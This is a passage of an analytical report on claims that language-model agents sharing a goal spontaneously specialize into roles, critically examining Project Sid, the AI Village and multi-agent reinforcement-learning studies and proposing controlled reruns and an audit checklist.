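# Spontaneous role specialization among language-model agents with a shared goal

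## What role specialization means and what could cause it

Role specialization is the process by which members of a group come to do different parts of the group's work. It occurs in insect colonies and firms, and researchers now also report it in groups of AI agents, programs in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. The reports that draw attention describe agents that shared one goal and took on different roles that nobody had assigned.

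Two projects made this claim well known. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from the AI developer Altera, describes villages in the video game Minecraft where agents became farmers, miners and guards, although they all had the same personality and community goal. The second project is the AI Village, a public experiment that the organisation AI Digest has run since April 2025. It began with four agents that each had a computer, shared a group chat and were asked to raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes one of them as the group's "Reddit ambassador" and its replacement as a specialist in making images.

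In a hypothetical case, three agents, A, B and C, share the goal of raising money for a charity. After a week, A writes nearly all the social media posts, B writes to past donors, and C looks after the donation page, although their instructions mention none of these jobs.

### How such an agent works

In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and usually a stored memory, so that it can act over many steps. The trained network is the base model, for example GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several agents may share one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats everything else as the harness, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of state.

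The base model has fixed weights, so the network's parameters do not change while the agent works. van Duijn and colleagues write a call to the model as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a and retains nothing afterwards. Whatever an agent learns on the job must therefore be in its context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next output, or in its memory, which is the notes that the harness saves outside the model and puts back into the context later. Agent A has at most gained better notes, and has not become better at writing posts in the way a person would after a week of practice.

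*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant notes, reasons over both, plans, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, and updates its memory with the result. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the Village's version. Each prompt contains some basic information from the organisers, the agent's own memory, recent messages from the group chat, and the agent's recent actions with the reasoning behind them. The model replies with one action, such as a click or a message, and the server executes it, takes a screenshot and prompts the model again. Every 40 actions, the agent is prompted to write down what it wants to keep, then starts afresh with only its memory. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes leave out the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again,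 which would end A's job in the fundraiser.

What an agent can see of the others varies widely between experiments. A Village agent reads the others' chat messages and can look at their projects in a shared code repository, but its prompt does not include their screens. In Project Sid, a software module summarised the others' activities for each agent, and the agent's prompt included those summaries when it set its next goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), agents can see almost nothing of one another. They play a game in which they propose whole numbers that have to add up to a hidden target, and after each round they learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low. They cannot talk, and they do not know how many others there are.

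Some designers also give each agent a persona prompt, which assigns it a name, character, skill or occupation. Riedl's personas had all of these, as well as an age and personal values.

An agent's next action can be written as a ~ f(p, m, x), where f is the base model, p the standing instructions, m the memory, and x whatever the agent currently observes, including anything the other agents have written. The ~ means that the model's output is partly random. These four inputs and the randomness are a fairly complete list of the possible sources of difference between two agents. If agent A posts while agent B writes emails, then at least one of f, p, m and x differs between them, or the random draw came out differently.

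### When a difference counts as a role

A role is a set of tasks that one agent does more than the others and keeps doing over time. Each of these three conditions rules out some published claims of role specialization.

Role specialization requires agents to differ in the tasks they do. At the group level, this pattern is called division of labor, and it exists when knowing which agent acted helps you predict which task was done. If agents A, B and C each split their time equally among posts, emails and the page, knowing which agent made a log entry would not help you predict the task.

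The difference between agents must also last. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that self-organizing agents reinvented their specialty for every task. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and 64 agents used 5,010, of which 54 percent occurred only once. Such a group looks highly specialized at any given moment, but no agent in it has a role in the sense used here.

Finally, the difference must show in what the agents do. A declared role is the job that an agent names as its own, or that a reader infers from its stated goals. An enacted role is the job that its recorded actions show it doing. If C announces itself as "donor relations lead" and then spends the week editing the page, its declared and enacted roles differ. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect such mismatches. The study extracted six behavioral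 traits, such as how much an agent plans, from 27,803 recorded runs of agents on 80 base models, and compared them with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The study left out runs with several agents, and personality traits are not jobs, so the finding applies to roles only by analogy, but it still supports checking an agent's log before relying on its declared role.

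*Project Sid* uses three criteria for specialization: agents should choose their roles and move between them autonomously, the specialization should emerge through interaction and experience without explicit direction, and behavior should match the role. The third is the same as the behavior condition above. The first two concern the cause of the pattern. If a definition includes emergence through interaction, researchers have to establish that cause before calling a pattern specialization, and in practice they can easily see the pattern and assume the cause. The conditions used here describe only the pattern and leave its cause open.

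### Five possible causes

**Instructions and personas.** The text that an agent starts with may make it behave differently from the others even when it assigns no jobs. A persona with a background in journalism will probably push A toward posts. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) shows how strong the effect of instructions can be. It studied a team of agents that solved mathematics problems together in assigned roles, including a Planner and an Executor. After the experimenters deleted the role clauses from the prompts, the share of first rounds in which every agent just gave its own final answer rose from at most 0.120 to at least 0.846. Part of the increase may have occurred because the version without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer.

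The environment can cause specialization. If only agent B has a working email account, B will write the emails, whatever the model or prompt. In the Village, the agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so Binksmith's team gave it a text command line and no graphical tools. It sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a screen.

**Differences between base models.** A group is homogeneous when all its agents run on one base model and heterogeneous when they run on different ones. Zhao and colleagues found that some tendencies follow the model across tasks and harnesses, though only 79 of the 318 features they examined met their criteria. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, compared the conversational profiles of agents that discussed a project plan. On a measure where 1 means identical profiles, heterogeneous groups averaged 0.56 and homogeneous groups 0.85.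 The profiles record behaviors such as taking the lead, agreeing and making small talk, so the difference is in manner and doesn't establish whether the agents divide the work.

Identical agents can take on different roles by accident, and memory can then make those roles persist. For example, one agent might happen to write the first social media post. Its notes then record that it handles social media, and its next prompt includes that note. The result is lock-in, where an early and partly accidental role becomes hard to leave because the agent's own history reinforces it. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a score for this kind of lock-in in a simulated society. The score levelled off at 0.972 among agents that all started with the same skills and 0.985 among agents with complementary skills, so unequal starting skills were evidently not needed. But the agents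 also interacted with one another, so the score does not isolate the effect of memory.

Specialization can come from the interaction itself, when each agent's job depends on what the others do. For example, agent B reads in the chat that agent A has taken the posts, so B turns to the donors instead. This requires some initial difference between the agents, because three identical agents with identical contexts and no randomness would all make the same move at the same moment. A random draw or a fixed speaking order is enough.

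We can tell these causes apart by removing all but one and seeing what specialization remains. The table shows the result we would expect in the fundraiser from each cause alone, except that the case for interaction includes the small amount of randomness it needs to start.

| The only cause left | Who gets which job | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and personas | The same persona gets the same job in every rerun | Swapping the personas swaps the jobs; putting the agents in separate rooms does nothing |
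| Environment | The job goes to whoever has the account, tool or starting position for it | Swapping the accounts swaps the jobs; separate rooms do nothing |
| Base models | The same model gets the same job in every rerun | Running all three agents on one model removes the difference |
| Chance fixed by memory | Different in every rerun, then stable | Wiping the notes deals the jobs afresh; separate rooms do nothing |
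| Interaction | Different in every rerun, but two agents seldom pick the same job | Separate rooms remove the pattern; if one agent drops out, another takes over its job |

Chance and interaction are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both give the agents different roles from run to run. Suppose each of the three agents picks one of three jobs at random, without knowing what the others pick, and its notes then keep it in that job. Of the 27 equally likely outcomes, 24 (89 percent) have at least two agents in different jobs, and 6 (22 percent) have all three jobs filled. This is a null model, a simple process that leaves out the claimed cause to show how much of a pattern arises without it. A report that the three fundraisers "took on different roles" is therefore almost no evidence of interaction. A report that all three jobs were filled in nearly every one of thirty reruns would be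 strong evidence, provided that nothing in the instructions, accounts or models distinguished the agents.

An ablation removes one component from an experiment and reruns it to see what that component contributed. Ablations can mislead when two causes have an effect only in combination. In El Kandoussi's experiment, each agent had a two-line prompt with its own nickname and a list of the other agents. When he emptied the prompt, his seven different models became as alike as copies of one model, with a similarity of 0.89. Someone who saw only that run would conclude that base models do not matter, although the comparison with copies, seen alone, would make them seem to matter most.

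His isolation test also needs careful interpretation. Agents showed at least one of the coded behaviors in 4.2 percent of messages when alone and 64.3 percent in a group, and he concludes that the differences come from interaction. But an agent working alone has no one to agree with or lead, so much of the drop follows from which behaviors he chose to count. His other evidence fits the last row of the table more directly, though there is little of it. One agent in each baseline group was broken by design, and the others responded to its absence 13 times, across 6 of 21 runs. In eight of those responses they only remarked on the absence, and in five they moved the work to another agent.

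### Unassigned roles and roles that interaction produced

Reading the instructions is enough to check whether anybody assigned the roles. Checking whether interaction produced them takes another experiment, in which the agents do not interact. Reports often treat these two claims as the same, but any of the first four causes above can produce unassigned roles without interaction. For example, if A, B and C run on three different base models and A still writes the posts when the three cannot interact, its role is unassigned, but the other agents did not cause it.

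Riedl's guessing game comes close to this case. He told no agent to guess high or low, and the agents could not communicate. Yet stable differences between them appeared once each had a persona. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes some of them as consistently guessing lower numbers. Their contributions also complemented one another in pursuit of the target only when Riedl added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He calls a group with only stable differences an aggregate, and one whose members also complement one another an integrated collective. The agents could still influence one another indirectly, since each reacted to a total to which all had contributed.

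A role can be both produced by interaction and assigned, as when B writes in the chat "A, please take the posts". In these reports, "nobody" usually means no human, and even that needs checking because until August 2025 any viewer could write in the Village agents' chat. Binksmith recalls viewers sending the agents off on random quests.

van Duijn and colleagues raise a further doubt, about Project Sid in particular. Farmers, miners and guards are abundantly described in the text on which the base models trained, so the agents may have retrieved these professions rather than invented them. This is a serious objection to any claim that a society invented its own trades. It does less damage to a claim about division of labor, because agents with one base model all retrieve from the same stock. Training can explain which jobs were on offer in the village, and something else has to explain why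 one agent farmed and another stood guard.

Designers' interventions can also be a confounding cause. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents living on a chat server who took on distinct social positions, with one agent as the hub that the others addressed most. The designers changed several things during the run, and they concede that they cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effect of their own reframing in explaining why the agents became more active on their own initiative.

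This report first checks what the agents received at the start, using Project Sid as the case, and then considers whether agents with fixed weights have any reason to specialize, as agents that train together do. It next compares claimed roles with actual work, then covers an index for division of labor and a null model from research on social insects. After that, it separates the effects of prompts, base models and memory from those of interaction, and uses the AI Village, which ran without controls, to test how much a reader can learn from a field record alone.

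## What Project Sid gave its agents before they took up professions

Altera's 2024 specialization experiments for Project Sid were smaller than the project's reputation suggests. Each simulation put 30 agents in one Minecraft village for 20 minutes, and Altera ran each version three times. Elsewhere, *Project Sid* equates four hours of play with 12 game days, so the professions had one game day to form and last.

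The agents ran on an architecture that Altera calls PIANO. Its ten modules, for memory, speech, goals and so on, worked at the same time, and a central controller made the high-level decisions from the module output that passed a filter set by the designers. A social awareness module built profiles of what the other agents wanted and intended. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the agent used these profiles to write itself a "social goal", such as making oak planks for a shelter. It then used that goal to form its intentions, which it turned into actions in the game.

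After each run, Altera gave the agents' goals to GPT-4o in rolling sets of five, and GPT-4o inferred a role from each set. The roles included farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. Roles differed between agents, and most agents kept theirs. In villages without the social module, agents had similar roles and did not keep them. When Altera tried other community goals, scouts and strategists appeared only in villages with a military goal, and curators and collectors only in villages with an artistic one. A plot of actions by role also seemed to support the finding of specialization, with farmers gathering seeds, artists picking flowers and fishers making rods and boats.

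Several of these results are less surprising given the agents' configuration and the prompt that produced their goals, both of which are in Appendix C of the report. Without that information, the results look like a society sorting itself into trades.

### The starting configuration

The appendix shows the settings of one agent, Loyd, and states that all agents in these experiments had the same traits and stored locations. Loyd's only two traits are that it is independent, preferring to work alone, and expressive, letting others know what it is doing. Neither trait is an occupation, but together they describe someone well suited to division of labor, who takes on a job alone and tells others about it. An agent that prefers to work alone has a reason to do something else when it sees its neighbors farming.

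The stored locations are five places with coordinates: the village square with its market and town hall, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, a cave with coal, iron and diamond ores, and some farmable land. All but the square are workplaces. From Loyd's starting point, the farmland is about 40 blocks away, the forest 90, the cave 110 and the pasture 250, so farming was the most convenient job. The list can explain why farming and mining were available, but not why one agent farmed and another mined, because every agent had the same list. Chance could explain much of that difference. If 30 agents each picked one of the four workplaces at random, all four would be occupied in more than 99.9 percent of runs.

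Starting positions are less clear. According to the report, the agents started in the same village, but its list of what they had in common does not include Loyd's exact coordinates. In Altera's own test of solitary agents, 25 agents started far apart in different terrain. After 30 minutes, some had collected fewer than 5 kinds of item while the best had 30 to 40, a gap Altera attributed mainly to where they started. Differences inside one village would be much smaller, but they could still decide who reached the fields first.

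Project Sid also gave its agents a community goal, which was to survive and create an efficient community in a Minecraft village. The military version of the goal was to have advanced technology, strong defenses and basic survival needs, and the artistic version was to have thriving culture, architecture and art. The wording of the goal was the only difference between the three kinds of village, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study. Altera concludes that the agents developed social structures suited to different objectives. The comparison establishes that one sentence of instruction changes which roles appear, but it is weak evidence for anything more, because a language model asked for a subgoal that serves strong defenses will readily propose scouting whether or not it is part of a society.

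### The prompt that ran every few seconds

The goal prompt contained the agent's name, the community goal, the two traits, a summary of what the other agents were doing, and the agent's current subgoal. It called for one subgoal in line with the community goal and ended with a question about whether the agent wanted to change its current one.

Each agent was told to keep its subgoal unless it had none or had already accomplished it. Altera had a practical reason for this rule. Agents were prompted every 5 to 10 seconds, or about 160 times in a run, so with even a one percent chance of switching each time, only one agent in five would still have its first goal at the end. The rule also favors professions over short tasks. An agent can finish "Gather oak logs" in a minute or two, but the goals that Altera prints for a typical farmer are about ensuring a stable food supply, which is never finished.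 An agent that adopts such a goal and follows the rule will farm until the simulation stops.

The other instruction was "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." Altera does not explain the ban, but it lists the agents' lack of vision and spatial reasoning and their poor building skills among the report's limitations, so the ban probably kept them from wasting time. It may also have added variety, since building is an obvious response to a request for a village, and agents inclined to build had to choose something else. The wording also matters because the rest of the prompt asks for a subgoal, which could be any task, and only this instruction presents the decision as a choice of what to be.

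Both instructions conflict with Altera's own criteria for specialization. The criteria exclude explicit constraints, and the ban is one. The instruction to keep the current subgoal limits how freely an agent can change roles. The roles were unassigned, since nobody told an agent to be a farmer, but they did not meet Altera's stricter standard.

The table sets each thing that Altera supplied against the result it could account for.

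| What Altera supplied | Result it could account for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Community goal | Scouts in military villages, curators in artistic ones | Why agents in the same village differ |
| Stored locations | Farming and mining as available jobs | Who takes which job |
| Preference for solo work | Agents avoiding a job that a neighbor already does | Any variety among agents that cannot see their neighbors |
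| Summaries of the others' activities | Different goals for agents with otherwise identical prompts | Whether agents fill gaps or merely scatter |
| Instruction to keep the subgoal | Roles that last | Why roles did not last without the social module |
| Ban on building | A wider spread over the remaining jobs | Why Altera still reports builders |

### How Altera measured the roles

GPT-4o inferred the roles from the agents' stated goals. They are therefore declared roles, in the terms used earlier, and the plots of roles over time show what the agents kept intending to do. Altera acknowledges that some sets of goals fit more than one role. In one of its examples, an agent labeled an engineer had five identical goals about advanced farming techniques and could equally have been labeled a farmer. In the other, an agent labeled an explorer was gathering rare resources for the village's museum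 collection and could have been labeled a curator. Altera found curators only in artistic villages, so that finding depends partly on how GPT-4o happened to label goals of this kind. The appendix prints examples of the labels but not the instruction given to GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o chose from a fixed list.

The rolling sets smooth out some brief changes in role, because each set covers 25 to 50 seconds and shares four of its five goals with the next. But Altera treated the villages without the social module in the same way and their roles still changed, so smoothing does not explain the difference between villages with and without the module.

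To compare whole villages, Altera calculated the entropy of the role distribution, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of agents in role i. Entropy is zero when all 30 agents are farmers and 2.58 bits when they split evenly over six roles. It measures how varied the roles are, but not how long agents keep them. If the 30 agents swapped jobs every minute, always with five in each role, entropy would stay at 2.58 bits even though no agent kept a role for more than a minute. For persistence, Altera's report relies on plots of each agent's role over time and gives no number for comparing villages. Other indices measure persistence directly.

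The plot of actions by role was meant to show that the roles governed behavior, and it is the study's closest evidence of enacted roles. It supports a link between goals and actions, which is not trivial because Altera had found that agents with several modules running at once may promise one thing and do another. But the plot has three weaknesses.

The plot groups actions by role rather than by agent, so it would look just as orderly if no agent kept the same role. For example, an agent that farmed for five minutes and then stood guard for fifteen would appear first in the farmers' row and then in the guards' row.

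An agent's goal comes before both its role and its actions. An agent with the goal of growing food collects seeds because of that goal, and GPT-4o calls it a farmer for the same reason. The label adds nothing that could determine the action, contrary to Altera's conclusion that roles strongly determined actions.

The third weakness is that the normalization can make rare actions look more specialized than they were. Altera normalized the action counts both within each role and across roles, to correct for very common and very rare actions. Some correction is reasonable, because there may be many more farmers than fishers. But suppose farmers took 10,000 actions and crafted 20 boats, while fishers took 100 actions and crafted one. Boats are 0.2 percent of the farmers' actions and 1 percent of the fishers', so scaling across the two roles gives the fishers 83 percent of boat-making, although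 farmers made 20 of the 21 boats. An action that one guard took once in the whole run would appear exclusive to guards. Without the raw counts, a reader cannot tell a real specialty from a single event.

The report is also inconsistent about the plot, which covers three simulations of 30 agents according to the text but only one according to the caption. The caption lists fences among the actions unique to guards, but in the text both guards and builders craft them. The caption also lists the iron pickaxe for guards, although the report's diagram shows it as the tool for mining gold and diamonds. There should have been no builders, because the role was banned. Perhaps agents ignored the ban; *Beyond Division of Labor* notes that agents in recorded runs disobey the role specifications in their prompts. GPT-4o may instead have read a goal about collecting wood for structures as a builder's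 goal, or the printed prompt may differ from the one used in those runs. These explanations have different consequences for the rest of the results, and the report gives no way to choose between them.

### What removing the social module establishes

The study's best evidence is its comparison of normal villages with and without the social module. According to Altera, both had the same community goal, traits and stored locations. Only the villages with the module developed varied and lasting roles, so the goal, traits and locations were not enough on their own. The module must have added something, and by far the most likely addition is information about the other agents.

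The agents may have used the summaries of their neighbors to fill gaps, for example by standing guard because nobody else was. Or the summaries may have led to different roles only by making the prompts differ. Thirty copies of one model with nearly identical prompts will tend to give nearly identical answers, which would explain why the villages without the module were so uniform. Once each prompt describes different neighbors, the answers vary, whether or not any agent is looking for a gap. Removing the module removes both the information and the variation between prompts, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

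The loss of persistence is harder to interpret. If the agents without the module still received the printed goal prompt, they were also told to keep their subgoals, yet their roles changed, so the instruction was not enough by itself. Agents with no view of the others may have set themselves small tasks, finished them, and moved on, as the prompt allowed. The goal logs would show whether this happened. Alternatively, the ablation may have removed more than the summaries. The figure caption mentions the loss of one social awareness module and the main text the loss of "social modules", and neither explains what, if anything, replaced the summaries in the prompt. A gap in the prompt may simply make an agent work badly, which could also cause its goals to change.

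Altera also ran this ablation only in the normal village, so it is unknown whether the military and artistic villages would have kept their scouts and curators without social information. Running it in those villages would have been a good test of how much the community goal does by itself.

### What happened to the claim afterwards

No other group appears to have published a rerun of these experiments. *Project Sid* has only one listed version, dated 31 October 2024, so the inconsistencies above remain. The public *Project Sid* repository contains the report and a readme, but no code or logs for checking them. The company has since become Fundamental Research Labs and moved to office software, according to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, so a reanalysis by the original team seems unlikely.

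*Emergence World* (2026), which introduces a platform for long simulations, cites Project Sid as having demonstrated spontaneous role specialization and gives its duration as four hours. Altera's experiment on friendships lasted that long, but the runs in which professions appeared lasted 20 minutes. BBC Science Focus describes a thousand agents left alone for days, some of whom became leaders and others priests. In the technical report, however, runs with over a thousand agents overloaded the server, and the analysis of culture uses one simulation of 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours. Its priests were 20 agents configured to be passionate believers with a mission to convert others. The BBC's account may include demonstrations that the report leaves out, but the priests in the report did not specialize spontaneously. Neither did the agents in the taxation experiment, who had occupations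 from the start. One of them was named Builder_Axel, and its first listed trait is that it is a builder.

Some of Altera's own remarks suggest that it shaped the agents through more than the published prompts. Its *What is Project Sid?* explains that agents focused on their own goals were best at acquiring technology but failed at collaborative tasks, so the team adjusted them to attend to social influence while keeping their goals. Robert Yang, who led the project, told BBC Science Focus that the team had to introduce mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing, for instance when agents got stuck in loops of polite agreement. Neither source ties these adjustments to the specialization runs, but the adjustments make it likely that the 30 villagers resulted from much trial and error aimed at getting agents to behave well in groups. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*,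 a sympathetic account of the project, also notes that the experimenters could prompt the agents with goals and use ChatGPT's ability to role-play to encourage interesting social dynamics.

Direct criticism of Project Sid has mostly concerned originality, and Altera concedes in its report that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how social innovations arise from nothing. On division of labor, Riedl wrote a year later that it was still unclear whether agents develop different roles and whether those roles complement one another.

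### A rerun that would settle the matter

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that researchers cannot identify the rule that produced a collective pattern from the pattern alone, and should instead intervene on the proposed rule and measure what happens. For Project Sid, that means keeping the village and varying three things independently.

- The goal prompt is either the original or a plain version that asks what the agent wants to do next, with no ban on building and no instruction to keep the subgoal.
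- The agents have either the two original traits or none.
- The summaries of other agents are real, absent, or borrowed from a different village at the same minute of its run.

The borrowed summaries are the important addition because they are as varied and realistic as real ones but describe agents who are not in the village. If the summaries only make the agents' choices more varied, borrowed ones should work as well as real ones. If agents instead use them to find unfilled jobs, villages with real summaries should fill more of the available jobs, with fewer duplicates.

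This gives twelve versions. Ten villages of each would make 120 runs of 20 minutes, or 40 hours of game time. That is a modest amount for a question that Altera's three runs per version cannot answer. The village has to be the unit of comparison because agents in the same village influence one another, so thirty agents are not thirty independent observations. Halfway through a run, the experimenters could also remove every agent doing one of the jobs. If agents respond to one another, another agent should take up that job, and the logs should show the switch only after the summaries show that the job is vacant.

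The researchers should determine roles from each agent's own actions, using a labeler that does not know which version it is labeling, and publish the raw counts. They should repeat the main comparison with other base models and reworded prompts. Altera reports that its agents could collect items as well as they did only with GPT-4o, so its results on roles may also depend on the model. Newer agents would make some of the original restrictions unnecessary. *Project Sid*'s agents could barely build, but *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team beat the game.

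If varied and lasting roles appeared with the plain prompt and no traits, and only when the summaries were real, Altera's claim would hold, with much stronger evidence than its own data provide. If roles lasted only when agents were instructed to keep the subgoal, the prompt would explain why they lasted. I suspect the prompt causes much of the persistence and information about others causes much of the variety, but Altera's experiments cannot confirm that.

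### A checklist for auditing a report of this kind

1. Identify the exact run behind the claim, with its number of agents, its length and the number of repetitions. Do not let a larger or longer experiment from the same project lend it weight.
2. List everything each agent had at the start: traits, goals, tools, possessions, position and stored memories. Mark what was identical for all agents and what the report leaves undocumented.
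3. Read the prompts that recur during the run as well as the opening one. Look for wording that offers occupations, forbids one, or asks agents to stick with what they are doing.
4. Establish what each agent could see of the others, and how often.
5. For every reported result, ask which of the supplied items could produce it alone, then look for a run without that item.
6. Find out whether the roles come from goals, announcements or actions, and what instruction the labeler had.
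7. Match each measure to its claim. Variety, persistence and exclusive tasks need separate evidence, and rare actions need raw counts.
8. For an ablation, ask what else stopped working when the component went.
9. Compare the text with the captions and the appendix, and check whether anyone outside the project can obtain the logs.

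## How agents trained together come to specialize

Project Sid's villagers ran on a network whose weights never changed, so practice did not make any villager a better farmer. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and reward in the same environment, and their weights change after every round of practice. Agents that start out identical sometimes take up different jobs, and researchers can explain how. Their explanation shows what a group needs to specialize, and so what to look for in a group that cannot learn this way.

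In most of this work the agent is a small neural network built for one game, not a language model. The network computes a policy, which is the probability of each action given what the agent observes. The designers assign numerical rewards to outcomes, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by above-average reward become more likely.

### How an accident becomes a role

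Suppose A and B from the fundraiser were learners of this kind. In each round, each agent either writes a post or emails a past donor, and the team gets a reward of 1 if they do different jobs and 0 if they do the same one. Let p be the probability that A posts and q the probability that B posts. Both probabilities start at 0.5, so the team succeeds half the time and neither job has a higher expected reward.

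Suppose A happens to post in a few more of the rewarded rounds, and training raises p to 0.51. When B emails, A now posts 51 percent of the time, but when B posts, A emails only 49 percent of the time. B is therefore rewarded slightly more often for emailing, so the next update lowers q. Posting is then the better choice for A, so p rises again, and this continues until A always posts and B always emails.

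The expected reward is J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), so its slope is 1 − 2q in p and 1 − 2p in q. Write p = ½ + x and q = ½ + y. Training that follows the slope changes x at the rate −2y and y at the rate −2x. The sum x + y therefore shrinks toward zero, while any initial difference x − y grows exponentially, which makes p = q = ½ an unstable equilibrium.

Nobody pays B for filling the gap, since both agents receive the same reward. Training strengthens B's emails because the team does better when B sends them. Had the accident favored B, the jobs would have gone the other way round. (Models of insect colonies contain a related loop, in which an insect that performs a task becomes readier to perform it again.)

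### When the learners share one network

Researchers often have all agents share one network so that the agents can pool their experience. But if A and B share a network and receive identical inputs, p equals q. The expected reward is then 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed ½ however long the agents train.

There are two ways around this limit. The designers can add an identity signal, an input such as the agent's number, so that the network can respond differently to each agent. The agents' observations can also differ, for example because A stands nearer to the mailbox. In that case an agent's position determines its job, and the agents swap jobs when they swap places.

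An identity signal makes different behavior possible but not necessarily easy to learn. Early in training, the network may respond to "agent 0" and "agent 1" in almost the same way, so an update from A's experience also changes B's behavior. If a fraction c of each update carries over to the other agent, the difference in the example grows at the rate 2(1 − c) instead of 2. When c is close to 1, the difference grows so slowly that random variation in the rewards can outweigh it.

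Two older systems relied on each agent observing something different. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The agents shared weights, but each acted on what it could see. Hiders earned 1 while the whole team was hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. After about 25 million episodes, they began to build shelters from boxes, and each hider often fetched its own box. The paper calls this an efficient division of labor and reports that teams of two and three locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes in place, respectively, than a single hider. But hiders that each fetch a box are doing the same job, so these are not roles in the sense used here.

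In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained agents directly to take on roles. One shared network turns each agent's observation into a role, represented as three numbers, and a second network turns the role into the weights of that agent's policy. They added two training objectives, one that makes an agent's role recognizable from its behavior over time and one that pushes any two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. Without these objectives, the system never won a battle on MMM2, a difficult map in the strategy game StarCraft II. With them, the roles it learned on that map matched the game's unit types, such as healers and shooters. On a map where all units were identical, the roles shifted during the battle with each unit's position and remaining health. The roles were emergent in the sense that the designers did not specify them, although they did train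 the system to have some.

### Seven adapters on one language model

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, applied this kind of training to language models with roughly two to four billion parameters. They froze the base model and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each agent. Software gave each agent a short menu of actions available at that moment, such as eating a particular apple, and then carried out its choice, so the agents did not steer themselves step by step.

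The menu was essential. Without it, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model fired its cleaning beam in 95.8 percent of 5,250 decisions, without ever turning to face the dirt first. Training on these raw moves raised the share to 98.4 percent, because rewards can only strengthen actions that an agent tries.

Cleanup, one of Mao and Perrault's three games, puts seven agents beside a river and an orchard for 150 steps. Apples regrow only while the dirt in the river stays below a threshold, and cleaning earns nothing by itself. Mao and Perrault gave all seven agents the same score for each episode, the team's total apples, and trained them in rounds of four episodes. If four episodes yielded 10, 10, 10 and 30 apples, only the last would be above average, and training would strengthen every choice made in it. An agent that happened to clean in that episode would learn to clean more, and one that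 happened to eat would learn to eat more. Each agent has its own adapter, so these changes stay separate.

Trained teams collected an average of 92.85 apples per episode over five training runs, while the untrained model collected none. In the one run whose roles Mao and Perrault checked, three agents ate, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved, though no prompt mentioned these roles.

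When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.10 apples. Its score sometimes jumped to about 55 during training and then fell back. The prompts printed in the paper include each agent's number, so a missing identity signal probably does not explain the failure. Mao and Perrault attribute it to cleaners and eaters learning conflicting lessons, which average out in the shared weights, as in the example above when c is close to 1. Their results on Commons Harvest support this. In that game, agents eat apples from shared patches and do not need different jobs, and the shared adapter scored 90.44, compared with 95.68 for private adapters.

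Private adapters alone did not produce specialization. When the agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, the average fell to 59.70 apples, all seven agents ate, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode.

The comparisons between versions rest on a single training run each. Mao and Perrault's apple counts are also inconsistent. They report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, or at least 171 in total, which is nearly twice the team's average, and they do not explain the gap. Heatmaps of where each agent went show eaters in the orchard and cleaners at the river, so I trust the split more than the counts. It is less clear how often the split occurs. With another base model, Cleanup scores averaged 105.69 with a standard deviation of 50.71 across runs, so some teams may never have specialized.

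### The solo test

The third game, Overcooked, has two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, each cook can reach everything needed to make a soup. In Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window.

On the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the trained pair made 6.80 deliveries per episode. One agent loaded onions in about 69 percent of its choices, and the other waited in 72 percent of its choices. From the score alone, the pair seems to work well together. Mao and Perrault then ran a solo test, in which they placed each trained agent alone in the kitchen and counted its deliveries.

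| Layout | Deliveries by the pair | One agent alone | The other alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 6.80 | 4 | 2 |
| Forced Coordination | 7.57 | 0 | 0 |

On the first layout, each agent had learned the whole job and the pair never used the counter for hand-offs, so Mao and Perrault conclude that the score overstated cooperation. Their description of one worker and one idler is slightly exaggerated. Even the better agent made only 4 deliveries alone, so the second agent must have contributed to the pair's other 2.80. Both cooks can also reach the same two pots, so one could finish a soup that the other had started, with no hand-off at the counter. Still, the two solo totals add up to 6, so two independent cooks would produce most of the pair's output.

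No cook, trained or not, could deliver a soup alone in the Forced Coordination kitchen, so the zeros there confirm only that the layout requires cooperation. The 7.57 deliveries are the evidence that the agents coordinated.

For a group of language-model agents, the test means giving one agent the whole task, with every account and tool that the group had, and comparing its output with the group's. It avoids a problem with El Kandoussi's isolation test, which counted behaviors such as agreeing that need a second agent, because the solo test counts finished work. The test needs three precautions:

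- A group of three has three times as many actions as one agent in the same period, so the fair comparison is with the sum of the solo totals, or with one agent that has three times as long.
- An agent may fail alone merely because its prompt or training leads it to expect a partner. Leaving an idle partner in place checks for this.
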